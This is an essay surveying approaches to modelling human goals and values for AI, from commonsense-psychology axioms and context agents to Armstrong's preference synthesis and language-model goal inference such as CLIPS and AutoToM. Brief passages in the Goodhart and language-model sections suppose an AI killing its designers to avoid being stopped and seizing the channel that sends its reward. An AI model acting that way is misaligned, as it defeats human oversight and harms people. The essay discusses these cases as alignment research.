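In English, if a person *a* wants *e*₂ and believes that *e*₁ would cause *e*₂, then she normally wants *e*₁ too. The full version adds that wanting *e*₂ causes her to want *e*₁, as a *subgoal* of *e*₂. A second, similar rule covers *prerequisites*, which make an action possible but don't cause the result.

Suppose Anna wants milk in her coffee. She believes pouring some in would achieve this, so she wants to pour it. She believes she needs the carton to pour, so she wants the carton. She believes going to the fridge would get her the carton, so she wants to go to the fridge. The chain can stop there because she can simply walk there. An observer who sees her walking can follow the same rules backwards to find a goal that would explain it.

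Other axioms define trying, succeeding and failing. You try to do something when you carry out one of its subgoals *because* it is a subgoal. Hobbs and Gordon's example is Pat, who wants to meet Chris and drives to a shop where, unknown to Pat, Chris is buying groceries. The drive may lead to the meeting, but Pat didn't go there to try to meet Chris. You succeed if your trying causes the result, and fail if you try and the result never happens. If the flatmate has finished the milk, Anna tries and fails. If the flatmate then comes home with a new carton and fills Anna's cup, Anna has neither succeeded nor failed, because she got her milk, but only by luck.

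The theory of belief also allows for people overlooking things. Someone who believes P, and believes that P implies Q, will normally come to believe Q if she has P in mind. Anna may know that milk goes off after a week and that she bought hers ten days ago, and still never conclude that it has gone off. Dennett's instructions for the intentional stance start by assuming that an agent believes every relevant truth available to her, so under them this lapse would need a special explanation.

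### What "etc" stands for

Many of these rules have exceptions. Anna may believe that she could also get a milky coffee at a café, but she doesn't want to go to both the café and the fridge. To allow for exceptions, Hobbs and Gordon add the condition "etc" to a rule, which stands for everything else that must be true for the rule to apply. A rule that holds only by default is called *defeasible*. Each rule has its own "etc", which a program can assume but never prove. The 2010 paper leaves a separate reasoning system to decide when the assumption is worth making.

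Gordon (2016), in *Commonsense Interpretation of Triangle Behavior*, built such a system by giving every "etc" a probability. Under one of his rules, *x* chases *y* if *x* is angry at *y* and an "etc" with a probability of 0.2 holds, so one angry person in five gives chase. The program works backwards from its observations to assumptions that would imply them, which is called *abduction*. It multiplies the probabilities of all the assumptions in each explanation, treating them as independent, and ranks the explanation with the highest product first.

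### Two triangles and a circle

Gordon tested this on Triangle-COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a set of 100 questions inspired by a short film that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people in 1944. In the film, two triangles and a circle move in and around a box with a hinged opening. Viewers described the shapes as characters with goals, feelings and relationships. Each question describes a similar scene and offers two interpretations. The people who checked the questions agreed unanimously on which one was right.

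In one scene, a circle runs up to a small triangle and pushes it, and a big triangle chases the circle. Is the big triangle angry, or does it want to say hello to a friend? Gordon's program found this explanation:

| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| An attack by the circle on the small triangle | 0.1 |
| The circle has the goal of attacking | 0.5 |
| Someone with that goal approaches | 0.3 |
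| Someone with that goal pushes | 0.1 |
| The big triangle likes the small one | 0.2 |
| Someone whose friend is attacked gets angry at the attacker | 0.9 |
| Someone who is angry gives chase | 0.2 |

The product is 0.000054, and the program found no explanation that scored higher. The product is small because the explanation contains many assumptions, but only the ranking of the explanations matters.

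The arithmetic also shows how one event helps to explain another. The program can always assume a chase without explaining it, at a probability of 0.01. If the chase is the only event observed, explaining it by anger about an attack requires the attack, the friendship, the anger and the decision to give chase. Their combined probability is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.0036, which is lower than 0.01. But once the program has assumed the attack to explain the push, only the last three factors count. Their product is 0.036, so anger becomes the better explanation.

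The program answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly, where guessing would get about 50. In 56 of those 91 cases, the right answer was part of its best explanation. In the other 35, the right answer appeared in a lower-ranked explanation, but still above the wrong answer.

These figures are weak evidence of how the program would do on new questions. Gordon wrote 136 rules to produce the inferences that these 100 questions needed, and another 116 to give each concept in them a starting probability. He chose all the probabilities by intuition. The program also didn't have to interpret any film, because the questions 

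gave it each scene already translated into logical statements such as "the circle pushes the small triangle". Gordon himself describes the questions as a development set and not a fair test. The score of 91 doesn't measure the book as a whole either. Gordon notes that his rules include very little about time, space, sets or scales, so most of the book's background theories had no part in the result.

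*Affinity-based Interpretation of Triangle Social Scenarios* describes a rival program that interprets such scenes mainly from which characters are on good or bad terms. The big triangle's anger is easy to guess from those relationships alone, so some of the questions may need much less psychology than Gordon gave his program.

### Missing knowledge and brittle reasoning

The program got nine of the 100 questions wrong, and seven of those were about how a character would feel. In one scene, a circle and a small triangle are hugging when a big triangle pulls the small one away. Gordon could easily have written a rule that people are unhappy when someone separates them from their friends, but it wouldn't have helped, because the program only looks for causes of what it observes. The unhappiness is an effect of the separation and doesn't cause anyone in the scene to act, so the program never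 infers it.

Two of the wrong answers, including one that was also about feelings, concerned characters who didn't do something. In one scene, a triangle goes to answer a knock at the door and hesitates. The logical version of the scene ends when the triangle reaches the door, so the program had no hesitation to explain. Gordon thinks this is harder to fix, because seeing a pause as hesitation is already an interpretation.

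In the last failure, Gordon's program couldn't finish within hours because there were too many combinations of explanations to search. In the scene, a big triangle and a circle each kiss a small triangle, wave and leave, and the program should conclude that the big triangle and the circle are the small triangle's parents. Describing this takes 11 logical statements. If each had just five possible explanations, there would be 5¹¹, or about 49 million, ways to combine them. The program also has to work out which unnamed characters in the different explanations might be the same one.

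In these nine cases the main trouble was in the reasoning or in the written description of the scene, partly because Gordon had already supplied the knowledge the program would otherwise have lacked. If the big triangle were instead chasing the circle to return a dropped wallet, the program would need a rule about lost property, because Gordon's four rules about chasing cover only playing tag, anger, robbery and trying to frighten someone. I expect missing rules would cause most of the mistakes on new questions, and each rule added would give the program more combinations to search.

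### Ten million facts

Hobbs told Dawson (2017), in *Everything a Computer Wanted to Know About Humans*, that a computer would need about 10 million rules to imitate human intelligence. He planned to write the first 10,000 carefully by hand, so that a computer could learn the rest from them. Hobbs and his co-author had written 1,400 axioms in fifteen years, or about 93 a year. At that rate, they would need a little over a century to write 10,000 and more than 100,000 years to write 10 million.

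The company Cycorp maintains Cyc, the best-known attempt to encode common sense on a large scale, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat was describing in print by 1995. Gordon and Hobbs, in their chapter *Formalizing Commonsense Psychology*, call it a confederation of thousands of "micro theories", or small collections of axioms. Cycorp's engineers write these, drawing where they can on the best published work. Cyc therefore reflects how the researchers behind that work usually proceed, which is to take a narrow problem, invent a slightly better logic for it and encode a handful of facts. Gordon and Hobbs complain that such researchers treat breadth as "somebody else's problem".

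In 2004 they had made a sharper criticism of OpenCyc, a public version of Cyc, and of another large collection. They argued that neither project had a systematic way to decide what to include, and that both were weak on psychology partly for this reason. A collection can have thousands of theories and still lack one that explains a familiar behavior, such as hesitating at a door. They were making a competing resource, however, and what they achieved was to cover a list of concepts, which is easier to demonstrate than an ability to answer questions that nobody has prepared for.

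Adding staff also doesn't help when nobody knows how to express the knowledge in logic. *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, a survey of the field, says that researchers are far from being able to represent most of the common sense needed to understand simple texts. It says they know little about how to represent social institutions, for example. Folk psychology is one of the better-developed areas.

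### What the axioms leave out of wanting

The rules about goals explain how one want leads to another, but they need a first want to start from. Hobbs and Gordon therefore give every agent a single top-level goal, which they call *thriving*. To desire something is, roughly, to believe that it is part of what would make you thrive. They deliberately leave thriving undefined because people differ so much about it. For example, one man risks his life to rescue strangers, and a religious ascetic chooses to live in pain. This is sensible in a theory of how people talk, but it means that the axioms can explain how Anna's desire for coffee leads her to the fridge, but not why she wants coffee.

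The idea of thriving also gives Hobbs and Gordon an odd account of weak will. They suggest that when people act against their own interests, we can treat their actions as part of a plan based on false beliefs about what will make them thrive. This implies that the man who smokes every day and regrets each cigarette wrongly thinks smoking is good for him. He would probably deny that, and a helper who relied on the theory would respond by telling him that smoking is harmful.

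Another of Hobbs and Gordon's rules is that somebody who believes she has a goal normally has it. In Armstrong's terms this is a normative assumption, since a machine that follows it would trust what people say about their own wants. Hobbs and Gordon accept that the rule isn't always true, but their axioms don't describe the people who are mistaken about what they want.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI safety, has written an informal list of what we mean when we say that a person deeply wants something. Some of it fits the axioms well. He expects such a person to use whatever she learns to pursue what she wants, and the subgoal rule covers this, because a new belief about causes produces a new subgoal. He also expects her to try to become someone who can get it, if she can't already. The axioms can represent this too, since acquiring a skill or a piece of knowledge may be a prerequisite.

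Much of the rest of his list is about restraint. A person who wants something doesn't usually trample on everything else she cares about to get it, or pursue it so far that it stops being good. She interprets her goal sensibly even when it is vaguely worded. Suppose Anna wants a warm house and believes that burning the bookshelves would warm it. The subgoal rule implies that she wants to burn the bookshelves unless the "etc" condition fails. It does fail, but the rule doesn't include the reason. Hobbs and Gordon can define conflicting goals, so they could add her goal of having somewhere to keep her books, but they leave it to the planning process to decide which goal should give way. Assigning the "etc" a probability of 0.001 would make the prediction about Anna more accurate, but a household robot couldn't use that number to work out which of her other belongings it may burn.

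Benson-Tilsen also expects deep wants to last as a person learns and changes, and the person to want them to last. The axioms can describe a lasting goal, but the ones about goals and subgoals don't distinguish a lifelong aim from a passing whim. He doubts that all the features on his list always go together, even in humans, so a theory that leaves some of them out might still describe many ordinary wants.

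Bridewell, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems*, finds similar gaps in other logical accounts of intention. In one of his examples, a beginner at darts aims at the bullseye three times and hits it once. By Hobbs and Gordon's definition she succeeded, because she was trying and her throw caused the hit. But experiments by Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe found that people expect skill before they call an action intentional, and most of us would call this hit luck. The definitions do better with his other example. Amelia wants to give away a coat, searches for it and gives up. She then takes a box of other things to a donation centre, not knowing that her mother has put the coat inside. She tried to donate the coat and it got there, but her search didn't cause this, so the axioms correctly imply that she did not succeed.

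The logic can easily express wants about wants, because it treats a person's wanting something as a state that can itself be the object of a goal. A programmer could therefore write that Charlie wants Doritos and also wants not to want them. Both statements would be consistent with the axioms, but a helper would still have to decide which want to act on.

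## The grocery shopper: taking the content from people's own mental models

Anna doesn't burn her bookshelves to warm the house, but Gordon and Hobbs's axioms cover her reason only with an "etc". A designer could instead write only the form of a planner by hand, and copy from people what they treat as their options. Charlie Steiner describes such a planner in *Hierarchical planning* and calls it a *context agent*.

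His example is a trip to buy groceries. To plan it completely in advance, Charlie would need one plan in case the peanut butter is on the second shelf and another in case it is on the third. He would also have to work out how hard to tense each muscle. Instead, he decides to cycle to the supermarket, buy vegetables and tofu, and come home. To start, he makes a more detailed plan for cycling there, which begins with putting on his shoes and coat, and then an even more detailed one for putting on his shoes.

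Planning in layers greatly reduces the number of options Charlie has to compare. Suppose the trip takes 15,625 muscle movements, and he can choose each from ten possibilities. There are 10¹⁵⁶²⁵ possible sequences. If he instead plans in six layers, where each plan has five steps and each step has ten options, the layers still cover 5⁶ = 15,625 movements, but a single plan has only 10⁵ = 100,000 possible versions. Because he works out only the first step of each plan in detail before moving, he can start after comparing 600,000 versions. However, he will never find a good plan that his coarse steps leave out.

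### The parts of a context agent

A *context* is a small model of part of the world. It contains a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each other state. It also has a rule for inferring the current state from everything the agent has done and observed. The goal comes from outside the context, as a reward that can depend on the starting state, the action and the resulting state. The agent can therefore use the same context for running errands whether it is shopping for tofu or batteries.

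The whole agent has these parts:

| Part | Meaning | On Charlie's trip |
|---|---|---|
| C | All its contexts | Errands, cycling, getting dressed, moving his limbs |
| c₀ and R₀ | The context and reward it starts from | Errands, with a reward for having food at home |
| Act | Actions that affect the world directly | Tensing a leg muscle |
| Obs | What it can observe | The shoes by the door |
| T | What each of the other actions opens | "Go to the shop" opens the cycling context, with a reward for arriving |

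The agent starts in c₀, finds the plan that earns the most reward there, and takes the plan's first action, *a*. If *a* is a muscle movement, the agent performs it, observes the result and returns to c₀. Otherwise it moves to a new context with a new reward,

T(*c*, *a*) = (*c*′, R′),

and plans again there. "Go to the shop" therefore has two roles. In the errands context, it is a step that will probably put Charlie in the shop. Once he chooses it, it becomes his goal in the cycling context.

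On the way, his bicycle light fails. When the agent's planning next gets down to the cycling context, it infers that the light is out, and the best action there is now "buy batteries". This takes it back to the errands context with a reward for getting batteries, where the best action is again "go to the shop". The two contexts can each lead to the other, whereas in many similar designs planning can only move from the general to the specific.

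The agent could also get stuck in a loop, planning to buy batteries but never pedalling. Steiner requires that it eventually make a real movement with probability 1, and suggests adding random noise to break such loops. If the agent has a 20 per cent chance of choosing to pedal on each round, the chance that it is still planning after 20 rounds is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent.

It is less clear how the agent remembers the batteries in the shop. It goes back to its original reward after every movement, so it has no shopping list. It will buy them only if, in some context it uses in the shop, it can infer from its history that the light is out. Steiner sets this inference aside as potentially impractical, because it matters little to his argument about values.

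### Why nobody robs the neighbour

Suppose that having food at home is worth 10 to Charlie. Going to the supermarket takes 2 units of effort and works 95 per cent of the time, so it is worth 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5. His neighbour is away and has a full fridge. Robbing her takes 0.5 units of effort and works 90 per cent of the time, so it is worth 8.5. A planner with this reward and both options will rob the neighbour.

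Designers could add a penalty for robbery, but they would then need penalties for shoplifting, raiding the food bank and everything else they don't want. Contexts copied from ordinary people contain common sense in the options they offer. In such a context, "get groceries" opens a list of shops, and robbery isn't on it. Similarly, a person who decides to "go over there" doesn't have to specify that he will walk on two legs.

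Steiner had hoped that a machine might learn its contexts without human guidance. Each context is a simplified description of some part of the world, and machines can learn some descriptions of this kind by compressing data and checking how well they can reconstruct it. Learning contexts without guidance would be hard even without the problem of robbery, because a new context has to describe something well and also consist of steps the agent already knows how to plan. The agent would also need some built-in curiosity, so that it tried new things and practised them.

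But nothing in this way of learning would rule out stealing food from the neighbour's fridge. Breaking into houses has its own states, actions and likely results, and a context for it could describe the world accurately. The machine would need a lot of information from people to learn that they don't count it as a way of getting groceries. Steiner admits that this ruins his hopes for learning contexts without supervision. Designers would also have to choose whose mental models to copy, since a burglar may consider options that Charlie doesn't.

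Copying the layers in people's planning may help to distinguish their wants from their mistakes. Steiner imagines someone who loses a racing game because he drives badly. If he steers just as badly whatever he is trying to do, a machine can attribute this to a low-level lack of skill, then look for the simple goal that best explains the rest of his play, which might be winning. This still requires the normative assumption that a bad driver is trying to get what he wants, but the designers have to make it only once for all his goals.

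A commenter suggested replacing separate contexts with a "giant soup of models", many of them active at once. The model "I am in the store" could stay active while faster models were used to find noodles. Steiner agreed that this would be more powerful and closer to real thought. But he wants the machine's decisions to match how people *understand* doing good, so he thinks the way people picture their own thinking matters too.

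### Fewer extreme solutions

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a worse guide to what you want when somebody tries hard to maximise it. If an AI has the goal "do good things" and searches every possible plan for one that passes some test of what counts as good, it may find the easiest thing that passes, then kill its designers so that they can't stop it. In a context agent, the same goal might open a context for choosing a charitable cause, and one of the causes might open a context for curing malaria, and the agent would then cure it.

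The agent still looks for the best plan in each context, but people's habits have already removed most of the strange ones. Steiner compares this to a *quantilizer*, a proposed kind of AI that picks at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of the things a person might do. If people would do something terrible one time in a million, such an AI would do it at most one time in 10,000. Steiner offers no comparable limit for context agents and hasn't tested such an agent. A context that is too broad could also bring back the original problem. If the malaria context includes every way of reducing the number of cases, the agent may choose one that kills the patients.

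The same commenter asked whether this meant telling the agent not to think creatively. Steiner answered that the agent could choose an action such as "design a new solution", combine existing contexts, or find surprising answers to difficult search problems. But that kind of search can also find disastrous answers that nobody expected. He conceded that each reward is valid only within its own context and doesn't extend to new kinds of state. He considers this limit a key feature of the design.

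A context agent has no single utility function over states of the world. Its aims are partly in T and partly in the details that its finer contexts fill in, so designers can't learn them just by reading R₀. They also can't easily take out its goals and give them to a more powerful planner, because the goals are mixed with its way of making decisions. And it will miss any plan for curing malaria that is better than the ones people can understand. Steiner is more inclined to see a preference for recognisably human plans as part of what people value, though someone who believes in one true utility function would call it a sacrifice made for safety.

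### Armstrong's partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong's plan for value learning also takes its content from people's mental models, but it ends by producing a utility function. He explains it in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

Suppose Charlie is going to the cinema and would like a friend to come. The model in his head contains the film, himself, and the friend's presence or absence. Almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting it. Armstrong calls a preference within such a small model a *partial preference*. Treating these models as the place to find people's wants is a normative assumption. It avoids the problem raised by Armstrong's proof about behaviour, because two people who behave identically may still have different models.

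A machine would first have to discover these models. It could ask Charlie questions, but a question can create a new preference, so Armstrong prefers short hypotheticals close to Charlie's present situation. The machine would then generalise from narrow preferences to broader ones, such as what Charlie likes to watch and with whom. Next it would put the preferences on a common scale, weight each by how strongly he feels about it, and add them up. On the scale Armstrong was using in 2019, the best possible outcome for each preference scores 1 and the average outcome scores 0.

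This procedure can say something about a man who wants Doritos and also wants not to want them. Suppose Charlie can have Doritos, fruit or toast. He rates them 9, 3 and 0 for taste and 2, 8 and 5 for health. The averages are 4 and 5, so the scaled scores are:

| Snack | Taste | Health | Total if taste has weight 3 | Total if taste has weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doritos | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fruit | −0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
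| Toast | −0.8 | 0 | −2.4 | −0.8 |

Health has a weight of 1 throughout. If Charlie cares three times as much about taste, Doritos score higher than fruit. But his wish not to want them is a *meta-preference* (a preference about his preferences) that can lower the weight of taste. Fruit scores higher once that weight falls below about 1.67. The machine still has to work out how strong the wish is, because that determines whether Charlie gets Doritos or fruit.

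The choice of scale is also a problem. If the average counts every listed option equally, adding a second flavour of Doritos with the same ratings makes Doritos and fruit tie in the last column, and adding a third puts Doritos ahead. Similarly, the driver seemed to prefer staying behind lorries once his designers had listed ten ways of overtaking. Armstrong says he has found no scale with all the properties he wants, though several seem acceptable to him.

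Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, differently from preferences about the world. He adds up preferences about the world, so a gain of 1 on one cancels a loss of 1 on another. He thinks identity preferences are more fragile and combines them in a way that avoids losing too much of any one. Both methods are defaults meant to ensure that the process always reaches an answer, and strong meta-preferences can override them.

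*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and reports that the example suggested there may be a cleaner way to combine them. Armstrong gave his whole approach a 10 per cent chance of being a possible route to safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance that some of its ideas would be very useful elsewhere. One problem he couldn't solve was that people would probably reject any list of "their" preferences simply because a machine had produced it.

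### Too many parts designed by hand

Steiner liked this plan more than most, but in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* he objected that it was mainly a list of parts designed by humans. For years, researchers tried to make computers recognise images with features they had designed and steps they could understand. They succeeded instead with much larger models that used much more computing power and almost no hand-designed features. The computer scientist Rich Sutton calls this pattern "the bitter lesson".

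Steiner compares designing value learning to designing a dam. Engineers learn how water, steel and concrete behave before they draw a blueprint, and he thinks nobody yet understands the equivalent materials for value learning. Much of the difficulty may be hidden within individual steps of Armstrong's plan. For example, a machine may need a general ability to understand people as agents before it can discover which mental model Charlie is using when he says he'd like company at the cinema.

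He also distrusts using meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. Armstrong's procedure sorts preferences by level and works down from the top, and the results at each level change how it handles the next, so a mistake at the top can affect everything below. Steiner describes the plan as repeatedly giving the job of modelling a person to "amnesiac single-shot modules". He thinks it needs all these steps because the AI never builds one explicit model of the person that would keep the answers consistent.

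When the podcast's host, Lucas Perry, raised the bitter lesson, Armstrong answered that it applies where people can check the result. Researchers can see whether a program has won a game or labelled a photograph correctly, so they can let it find its own methods. But they have no correct set of human preferences to compare with a machine's answer. The same data allow many answers, and Armstrong's hand-written rules are meant to exclude the disastrous ones. One of his rules is not to simplify people's preferences too much. More data couldn't show whether that rule is right, because the data don't contain the ideal outcome.

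This follows from Armstrong's work with Mindermann, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks a bigger model and more data would be enough. It doesn't show that his particular rules are right, or that people can write down the hidden parts. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that most people have strong opinions about how to combine preferences, but that identifying the mental models is the more important half of the project. Steiner expects hidden work in that same half. Steiner's own design is also vulnerable to the bitter lesson. *Hierarchical planning* admits that context agents belong with the clever designs that have tended to lose to larger computers, and that they seem poorly suited to being trained as a single system.

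### What a utility function leaves out

Armstrong wants a utility function because it is stable. He thinks people and machines with other kinds of preferences will lose things they value for no reason, and will drift until they have a utility function. He also thinks utility functions can represent almost anything. For example, the utility function of someone who believes in following moral rules could assign 1 to obeying them all and 0 to breaking any.

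*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that the numbers leave out the meaning of the values behind them. A preference only ranks one option above another. When people value something as healthy, beautiful or funny, they also describe it, and the description helps them judge new cases. If Charlie prefers tofu to steak because he cares about animals, he may welcome meat grown in a laboratory. If he is worried about his health, his view will depend on what is in the meat. A utility function that covers only tofu and steak is the same in both cases.

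Many values aren't simple features that a machine can observe, which makes it hard for designers to treat each value as a feature and let the utility function add them up. To decide whether an action is helpful, you have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. Judging whether a research paper is novel means comparing it with what the field already knows.

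A utility function also assumes that people can always compare their options. Suppose someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equal. If they were equal, an extra £10 on one side would make her prefer that side. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites experiments in which people's preferences have such gaps.

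The paper instead proposes modelling decisions in three stages. A shopper first judges each meal separately by price, health and kindness to animals. She then weighs these judgements against one another as far as she can in that situation, leaving some meals unranked. Finally, she chooses using whatever ranking she has. A helper with this model could see that she chose tofu for the animals' sake and notice when she has no settled preference. It would still have to learn what she means by "healthy" and "kind", and her choices alone may not provide enough information.

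Armstrong could correctly reply that a large enough utility function would also give the right number to laboratory meat, but somebody has to find that number, and Charlie's reasons are the best guide to it. Context agents keep more of this structure than a single utility function does, since choosing to "help animals" could make different plans available than choosing to "eat well". But the reasons appear only in the links from one context to another, and a machine could copy those links without representing why people made them.

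### Familiar cases and strange ones

Both designs copy concepts that people learned from ordinary life. In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, Alexander (2018) explains why this may not be enough outside ordinary life. He starts with happiness surveys. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they are asked about positive emotions, and African countries when they are asked about meaning.

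Alexander imagines a child learning what happiness means. Her father says that a millionaire with a loving family is happy, and her mother says that a prisoner in constant pain is sad. She can't tell from these examples whether happiness means being satisfied with your life or feeling good, because the millionaire has both and the prisoner has neither. Suppose that Finns score 8 for satisfaction and 5 for good feelings, and Costa Ricans score 6 and 8. A child who gives satisfaction four fifths of the weight and good feelings one fifth will think the Finns are happier, by 7.4 to 6.4. A child who reverses the weights will think the Costa Ricans are happier, by 7.6 to 5.6. The two children could agree about almost everyone they meet and never discover that they mean different things by happiness.

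He thinks morality works the same way, only with wider disagreements. Under nearly every moral system, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism might imply that we should fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might imply that we should sing hymns forever. Most people follow a mixture of systems that give the same answers in daily life, so when the answers conflict, they may find all of them repugnant.

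A context agent that learned from today's charities would have a plan for fighting malaria, but none for redesigning human nature. To extend its contexts to such a case, designers would have to choose which of several diverging intuitions to follow. Armstrong's procedure has the same difficulty when it extends partial preferences. He asks whether going to the cinema with a friend in virtual reality would count as being with the friend, and how much interaction that would take, but Charlie's model of an evening at the cinema doesn't include the answer.

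The commenter who saw value learning as a generalisation problem read Alexander's essay as another example of it, but still proposed asking people. Steiner's worry about hasty and contradictory answers is most serious here. If a machine asks only about the cases it finds hardest, people will increasingly face questions they can't answer well, and it may treat their guesses as strong evidence. He accepts that people who agree about everyday cases can reach very different conclusions about trolley problems or utopias.

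As a precaution, Armstrong would avoid futures where people's moral categories break down, since he thinks a large loss is more likely there than a large gain. He doesn't object to a hugely transformed future in which the categories still work. But the categories can fail even without new technology. In one of his examples, voters elect a dubious leader who begins to rule as an authoritarian. People think they should resist a tyrant but put up with a bad elected government and oppose it by democratic means. This leader fits partly into both categories, and most people have no partial preference about him because they have never considered such a case.

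## Language models as the source of common sense about people

Steiner's planner and Armstrong's procedure both require knowledge of people's mental models. People have written down a lot of what they know about one another, so text is an obvious place to look. In 2019 Steiner planned to examine whether anyone could solve AI safety by prompting GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released that year, with "Q: What does the human want? A:".

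GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word of a text, but when the text was a question about the year of Magna Carta, the most likely continuation was the answer. Nobody had to find the part of the network that stored dates. Perhaps training on text would also produce a model of what people want, which designers could use by asking it questions.

Steiner then proposed a more ambitious version, in which one network would turn both sentences and camera images into the same internal code, so that a description of a scene and a film of it would have nearly the same encoding. Designers would describe a good future in English, and the machine would choose actions that made the world match the description. He hoped this would give the machine human concepts. An image classifier may learn to recognise dogs by the texture of their fur, and then fail on a hairless dog. A machine that has to use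 the word "dog" as people do is more likely to form a concept that includes hairless dogs.

He published the scheme as a post-mortem. A machine can hold a decent conversation and extract facts from what people say without treating them as agents, so neither skill shows that it could choose actions that are good for them. He thought language would help with everyday tasks, such as turning "Charlie wants to go to the gym" into sensible actions, but he doubted that the machine would model people the way they want to be modelled.

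A commenter pointed out a simpler failure. If designers reward the machine for receiving the text "you did what we wanted", its best plan is to take control of whatever sends the text. Steiner agreed that this was a serious problem but thought the shared code would work against it, because people would describe the result as a machine guarding a text channel rather than as human values being satisfied. The commenter expected ordinary research to supply the common sense eventually, and thought the hard part would be getting a machine to act on instructions it had interpreted correctly.

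Several research groups have since used a language model to supply knowledge about people and situations, and a hand-written agential model to infer what follows from that knowledge.

### Three plates and a request for forks

Suppose Anna puts three plates on the table and asks her household robot, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She hasn't said how many. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CLIPS that can work out the number.

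CLIPS infers goals with Bayes' rule, like the model of the student at the food trucks, but it uses what people say as well as what they do. It assumes that Anna makes one plan for herself and the robot together, carries out her own part with noisy rationality, and sometimes announces a few of the steps. CLIPS represents those steps as a formal command, and a language model estimates how likely someone is to express that command in Anna's words.

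Here is a simplified version with three possible goals, all equally likely beforehand:

| What Anna wants | Chance she puts out three plates | Chance she uses those words | Both | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner for three | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 96% |
| Dinner for two | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.006 | 3% |
| Soup for three | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | Under 1% |

The robot can't tell dinner from soup using the plates alone, or two people from three using the words alone. Together, the plates and words leave little doubt that it should bring three of each.

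The language model supplies only the third column. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the rest by hand, including the list of goals, the rules of the simulated world, the planner, and the choice of which steps are worth mentioning. They also made CLIPS infer Anna's goal only from what she does and says. If the robot had stood still so far and treated its own behaviour as part of her plan, it might conclude that she wants something she needs no help with.

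CLIPS helps by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost to the person across all the goals that are still plausible. In one test, a player looking for a gem asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. CLIPS opens the one that leads to two of the gems she may be after.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it on 30 puzzles with four gems and locked doors, and on 25 tasks in a simulated household. Each method's score is the average probability it gave to the true goal. The scores can't reach 1 because the evidence sometimes fits several goals equally well.

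| Method | Puzzles | Household |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images | 0.29 | Not tested |
| 100 human participants | 0.67 | Not tested |

Guessing among four gems would score 0.25, so GPT-4V did hardly better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because GPT-4V saw only the last frame of each animation, the puzzles require a lot of spatial reasoning, and current models are several generations newer. The comparison with words only and actions only is more informative, since it shows that the hand-written planner combined two kinds of evidence that are each much weaker alone. But the researchers designed the problems, and the simulated person who received the help planned the way CLIPS assumes. CLIPS also checks every goal in turn, which becomes impossible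 when the list is long.

### Letting the language model choose the parts

In CLIPS, designers still decide which goals a person might have. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) leaves that to the language model, along with most of the other content. The system answers questions about people in stories. For example, a florist named Kavya sees a batch of fresh roses. A monkey sneaks into the shop and nibbles the petals without her knowing, and she starts arranging the roses in a bouquet. The system is asked whether she believes the roses are fresh or damaged.

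AutoToM first has a language model (GPT-4o in the tests) extract the events from the story. The model then proposes the smallest set of mental variables that might be enough to answer the question, here what Kavya has observed and what she believes. It suggests a few possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that connect the variables, such as how likely she is to believe that the roses are damaged if she hasn't seen the monkey. A fixed program combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

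The first attempt gives a probability of 50 per cent that she thinks the roses are fresh, which is useless. AutoToM detects this by giving each model a score,

U = −H − *α* × (number of mental variables),

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain answer and ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for a coin toss. With a penalty of 0.04 for two variables, the score is −0.733. The threshold is −0.693, so a model that is no better than a coin toss can never pass.

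The program therefore adds Kavya's goal and considers her action. Suppose the language model gives a probability of 0.9 that a florist who wants a fresh bouquet would arrange these roses if she thought they were fresh, and 0.1 if she thought they were damaged. The answer becomes 90 per cent, its entropy falls to about 0.325, and the third variable raises the penalty to 0.06. The score is now −0.385, and the program stops. If adding variables hadn't helped, the program would have looked further back in the story.

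Zhang and colleagues still wrote AutoToM's list of possible mental variables by hand (goals, beliefs, observations, and beliefs about other people's minds). They also specified how these connect, so that what people see affects what they believe, and beliefs and goals together lead to action. But AutoToM has no hand-written planner. It uses the language model to predict how someone with a certain goal would act, so any assumption about how rational people are comes from the language model and is not written down.

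These are the percentages of questions that AutoToM and plain GPT-4o answered correctly:

| Test | What makes it hard | GPT-4o | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Beliefs about a changing scene | 77.0 | 88.3 |
| BigToM | Open-ended stories like Kavya's | 82.4 | 86.9 |
| MMToM-QA | Very long descriptions, from video and text | 44.0 | 75.5 |
| MuMA-ToM | Several people, from video and text | 63.6 | 81.4 |
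| Hi-ToM | Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs | 50.0 | 72.5 |
| Average | | 63.4 | 80.9 |

When the researchers specified the right variables for each test by hand, the average rose only to 82.7. So the language model was nearly as good as they were at choosing variables, at least from a list they had written.

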